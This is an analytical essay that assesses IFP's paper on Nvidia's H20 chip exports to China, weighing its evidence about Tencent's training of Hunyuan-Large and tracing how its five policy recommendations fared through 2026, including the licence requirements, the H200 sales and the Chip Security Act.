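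IFP compares Hunyuan-Large with DeepSeek's V3, a model of similar size. The paper's main text gives V3's training time as four months, but its appendix gives less than two and attributes that figure to DeepSeek's own report. If V3 took four months, the comparison fails, because IFP's minimum for Tencent is also four months. Even the shorter time is weak evidence, because DeepSeek's H800s had about five times the computing power of 2,703 H20s and would be expected to finish sooner.

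IFP has a better argument based on timing. Nvidia began mass-producing the H20 in the second quarter of 2024, and Tencent released the model on 5 November, at most 218 days later. At 40% MFU, 2,703 H20s (the threshold in TF32) could not have finished training the model in that time, but 4,545 (the threshold in FP32) could have. So if Tencent trained the whole model on mass-produced H20s, it probably exceeded the threshold as measured in TF32, but not necessarily in FP32.

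It is unclear whether Tencent trained the whole model on H20s. IFP notes that the instructions accompanying Tencent's statement cover only fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a pre-trained model. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computing that pre-training does, and the figure of 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations is for training the model, not fine-tuning it.

IFP says that an independent analysis confirmed the use of H20s. In it, Gupta and colleagues state flatly that Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s, but they identify the chip from the same Tencent file. They also tested how much they could infer from code alone. Tencent's training script uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and a way of sharing memory between chips that Nvidia restricts to data-centre products. These features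 narrow the choice to a few modern data-centre chips, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the code can't narrow it further. An A100 or H800 would fit as well as an H20.

"The H20 Problem" also notes that Tencent had reported using A100s and H100s for other models, so it may have had better chips for pre-training. The paper credits the H20 with three-quarters of the H100's performance, but the H20 has only about 15% of the H100's dense computing power. This makes pre-training on H20s look much more attractive than it was. The paper also doesn't estimate how many chips Tencent used.

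Tencent's own statement is good evidence that it used H20s for some training. It may have used them for pre-training, but the public evidence does not establish this, and it takes a further inference to conclude that Tencent had a cluster above the threshold. IFP is much more confident in its summary than in its main text. The summary states as fact that Tencent put H20s into a training facility and calls a breach of the rule "very likely", while the main text says only that Tencent "may have used" the chips for Hunyuan-Large. Nellis and Freifeld quoted the stronger version in a Reuters report published the same day, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

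### The government's stated reason

Nvidia told investors that US officials had informed it on 9 April, six days before IFP's paper came out, that the H20 now needed a licence for export to China. The stated reason was the risk that the chips might be used in or diverted to a supercomputer in China. That reason closely follows the wording of paragraph (b), so the government took the legal route that IFP was about to recommend.

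The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, although the legal definition of a supercomputer mentions neither kind of bandwidth. Nellis and Freifeld explained that fast connections to memory and to other chips could make the H20 useful in supercomputers despite its limited computing power. Officials seem to have shared IFP's worry about chip properties that the performance limits did not cover, and the supercomputer rule let them act without writing a new rule.

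In a note added after publication, IFP wrote that the government had told Nvidia that exporting H20s "violates" the supercomputer restrictions. Nvidia's disclosure describes only a risk, which is all that paragraph (b) requires, and does not mention any existing supercomputer or any finding against Tencent, DeepSeek or Nvidia. Earlier shipments could still have been illegal, because an exporter has to follow the rule even without a notice from BIS. To prove that, the government would need evidence of what Nvidia knew when it shipped the chips.

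## The policy record: what became of the five recommendations

### Stopping the shipments and investigating the buyers

IFP first asked BIS to send Nvidia an is-informed letter. It also suggested a milder "red flag" letter, which would have formally notified Nvidia of the grounds for suspicion and so obliged it to investigate, without stopping the sales.

The paper cannot have caused the licence requirement, because officials had already told Nvidia about it on 9 April 2025. Nellis and Freifeld report that on 14 April officials added that the requirement would stay in place indefinitely. The law firm Miller & Chevalier inferred in its *Trade Compliance Flash* that BIS had sent is-informed letters to Nvidia and AMD, probably to prevent stockpiling while officials worked on a new policy.

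The licence requirement was broader than the supercomputer rule. According to Nvidia's disclosure, it applied to China, Hong Kong, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of them. A ByteDance data centre in Malaysia would therefore have needed a licence for H20s.

Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchases it had already committed to, but the actual charge was $4.5 billion. In its results for the quarter, Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement took effect, had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. These three sales figures total $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion in orders that IFP cited. The letter also seems to have come late. At $12,000 a chip, Nvidia had already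 sold about 380,000 H20s, more than a quarter of the 1.33 million that IFP described as pending, although some of those chips may have filled older orders.

The ban lasted about three months. In July 2025, the administration agreed to license H20 sales again after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump at the White House. In August it announced that the government would take 15% of the proceeds. Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not published any regulation requiring this (Fortune, 2025). Fortune dates the first licences to July, while Nvidia's annual report dates them to August.

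From August 2025 the main obstacle to H20 sales was in China. On 31 July China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. According to Fortune, Kress still thought Nvidia could sell up to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if what the company called "geopolitical issues" eased. Nvidia sold about $50 million, according to the research firm TrendForce, and Kress blamed the shortfall on geopolitical tensions and growing competition. Nvidia's annual report puts all H20 revenue under the new licences at about $60 million, or some 5,000 chips.

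There is no public record that Nvidia followed IFP's second recommendation, to investigate whether its buyers had already built supercomputers. The nearest case is the US government's smuggling inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China. According to the Commerce and Justice departments, Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list a month later (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

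### Controlling chips by their memory

For the longer term, IFP proposed two ways of controlling inference chips. Under the first, BIS would restrict any data-centre AI chip packaged with HBM that would itself need a licence if sold separately. This reuses an existing definition, but it would treat a chip with one small stack of modern HBM like a chip with six. Under the second, BIS would add a memory bandwidth limit to the existing limits on TPP and performance density. IFP thought this more flexible because BIS could adjust the limit as the technology changed.

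BIS was already using memory bandwidth to restrict chip exports when IFP proposed doing so. In April 2025 Intel told Chinese customers that a chip now needed a licence if it reached 1,400 gigabytes per second (GB/s) of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of input and output, or 1,700 GB/s of the two combined, according to press reports relayed by TrendForce. The H20's 4,000 GB/s is nearly three times the memory limit. But an is-informed letter, the private notice BIS can use to impose such limits, binds only the company that receives it, whereas IFP wanted a published rule.

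Memory bandwidth entered the export rules in January 2026, but in a rule that loosened controls on chip sales to China. On 8 December 2025, Trump had announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The H200 has the H100's processor with more and faster memory. BIS carried out the decision in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It had previously presumed it would deny license applications for such sales, but now reviews them case by case if the chip has a TPP "less than 21,000" and a "total DRAM bandwidth" of less than 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers and includes HBM.

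The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, is well below both limits. The H20 has 11% of the maximum permitted TPP and 62% of the maximum permitted bandwidth. IFP had wanted a bandwidth limit to bring more chips under control, while BIS used one to decide which controlled chips it might approve for export. The rule did not change the threshold at which a chip needs a licence, so it would not have brought the H20 under control.

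BIS's definition of bandwidth nonetheless suits IFP's purpose. It adds up the traffic between the processor and all its DRAM, inside or outside the package. A chipmaker could not avoid a limit defined this way by using a fast memory other than HBM, as it could under IFP's first design.

The rule also made part of the second recommendation a formal requirement. An exporter must describe how the buyer screens its customers and secures its site, and list remote users from China and six other countries. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Exports of a chip to China, measured by total TPP, may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. The exporter must also rule out military, nuclear, missile, chemical and biological uses. That list omits supercomputers, the stated reason for stopping the much weaker H20 nine months earlier.

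### The H200 sales

Approvals came faster than sales. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. These figures come from a House committee report described in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries accounted for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000.

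Beijing again limited imports. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November because China had not approved large-scale imports, and several big internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. At the reported price of $27,000 each, that is roughly 89,000 chips.

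The table converts these numbers into H20s, treating every chip in the H200 programme as an H200.

| | Chips | Computing power, in H20s | Memory bandwidth, in H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 orders of early 2025 | 1.33 million | 1.33 million | 1.33 million |
| H20s sold under licence from August 2025 | about 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| H200-class chips approved by May 2026 | 879,868 | 5.9 million | 1.06 million |
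| H200s sold in the quarter to October 2026 | about 89,000 | 590,000 | 107,000 |

The approvals covered more than four times the computing power of the orders that IFP wanted to stop, but about 80% of their memory bandwidth. Even one quarter's sales provided over 100 times the computing power of all the H20s sold under licence.

The programme stalled in November 2026. Huang resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Days later BIS issued an interim rule on remote access, the renting of chips in data centres outside China. Tang reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users, and that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements. None of IFP's five recommendations dealt with remote access, although a Chinese company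 that can rent chips in Malaysia has less need to import them.

On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. An Nvidia spokesperson told Huamani and Rugaber that shipments had stopped despite existing approvals, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said these older chips needed no further restrictions.

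### A team to see the next gap coming

IFP's fourth recommendation was to set up a technical team, ideally in the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The team would estimate what upcoming American and Chinese models and chips could do, report on the consequences for national security, and help set the technical limits in export controls. IFP argued that NIST could hire quickly and pay well by government standards, and that industry trusted it.

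In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included assessing foreign adversaries' AI systems and the state of international competition, which is close to the first of IFP's tasks. That autumn it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which it found behind American models in performance, cost and security. The evaluation tested models that had already been released, whereas IFP wanted predictions of which chip would matter a year later.

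Such a team probably would not have caught the H20 sooner. IFP wrote that the importance of inference chips had been apparent to engineers for almost a year. In fact, Patel and colleagues had publicised the H20's inference speed in November 2023. Officials also knew about the H800 problem for ten months before they acted. In both cases, the government was slow to act on information it had or could have read.

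The Megaspeed affair also suggests that a team inside Commerce might not have had much say. Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid upsetting relations with China. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule that followed, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

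### Checking where the chips are

IFP's last recommendation concerned smuggling and relied on delay-based location verification. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip, which proves that the reply came from that chip. The server times the round trip, and because no signal travels faster than light, that time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

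Singapore and Hong Kong are about 2,600 kilometres apart. Light takes 17 milliseconds to travel there and back in a vacuum, and about 26 in optical fibre. If a chip licensed for Malaysia responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it cannot be in southern China. A smuggler can only add to the delay, so a distant chip cannot pass for a near one unless someone extracts its key. A slow response is weaker evidence, since the network may be congested. According to IFP, the method needs no new hardware. It is less conclusive near borders, and IFP claims only that it can identify the country a chip is in.

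IFP wanted BIS to encourage location verification rather than require it. Chips that could verify their location would face lighter restrictions on export to countries where smuggling was common. The only precedent IFP cited was an authorisation for trusted data-centre operators, which required location checks. A month after the paper came out, BIS announced that it would rescind the broader AI chip export rule that contained this authorisation.

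Congress has instead considered a mandate, the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025 and would require exported AI chips to carry some means of detecting diversion. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and counts periodic on-site audits as a sufficient mechanism. Because audits would be enough, the act could become law without requiring any chip to respond to a timed signal. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence before they arrive.

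The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though he said the company had put nothing in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) takes his account from MIT Technology Review. In December 2025, Nvidia had announced optional monitoring software that can help data-centre operators locate their chips. In mid-November 2026, lawmakers were still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, with a final text expected in December.

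Location checks meant to catch smugglers may also put off buyers whom Washington is willing to supply, a drawback that IFP did not discuss. When China's regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, it cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to include tracking features.

### Whether blocked sales go to Huawei

The main objection to IFP's programme is that blocking sales hands the Chinese market to Huawei. Chinese developers would learn to use Huawei's software, their purchases would fund its next chips, and the United States would lose whatever influence it gains from Chinese dependence on Nvidia. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). BIS similarly argued that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

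IFP replied that Huawei could not make enough chips. The company had obtained more than two million processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through shell companies and had stockpiled over a year's worth of HBM, which IFP thought was enough for about a million Ascend 910Cs. After that, Huawei would have to rely on older technology. IFP added that, under the regulations, a foreign product undermines a US control only if it is comparable in quality and available in sufficient quantities.

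On paper, a million 910Cs have the memory bandwidth of about 800,000 H20s, or 60% of the disputed order, and several times the order's computing power. For new production, though, IFP's later work supports its reply. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) estimates that a million H200s would give Chinese laboratories about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026. That puts Chinese output at roughly 250,000 H200s' worth, or 1.7 million H20s' worth.

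The same output is much smaller when measured by memory bandwidth. If it consisted entirely of Huawei chips, which have less bandwidth for their computing power, it would equal between 200,000 and 500,000 H20s, depending on the model. The shortage was therefore worst in bandwidth, the property that made the H20 valuable.

The objection is about the longer run, so low output in 2026 does not refute it. But it also assumes that China will stay dependent on American chips if the United States keeps selling them. Washington reopened sales of the H20 in 2025 and allowed the far stronger H200 in 2026, and Beijing restricted both, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. Reuters attributes the H200 restrictions to China's wish to rely less on American technology. The April 2025 ban may have strengthened that wish, as Leicht had warned such a step might, but the offer of better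 chips did not reverse it.

### Whether chips for China displace chips for American buyers

IFP's March 2026 study of the H200 is more careful about lost manufacturing capacity than "The H20 Problem" was. IFP found only weak public evidence that selling existing stock to China would deprive American customers of chips. Nvidia had up to 950,000 H200s on hand, and recorded sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. However, rental prices for H200s in American clouds had risen, so some buyers might have wanted the stock at the price offered to China.

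The evidence is strong for new production. TSMC's most advanced production lines, its packaging capacity and the supply of HBM were all oversubscribed. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM and the newer B200 uses eight of the same type, so making 100,000 H200s uses enough memory for 75,000 B200s. Since a B200 has about 2.3 times the processing power, the United States would lose 1.7 units of computing power for each unit China gained. Nvidia reportedly faced this trade-off in early March, when it moved manufacturing capacity from H200s to its next generation of chips while it waited for Beijing's approval.

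Most of this reasoning applies to the H20, which used the same kind of packaging and the same TSMC process as the H100, but the 1.7 figure does not, because the H20 has an older type of memory. IFP's claim also holds only for H20s that Nvidia had yet to make, since stopping sales could not free capacity that had already been used. Nvidia had designed the H20 mainly for China and wrote off $4.5 billion when it lost that market, although it later sold some of the stock elsewhere.
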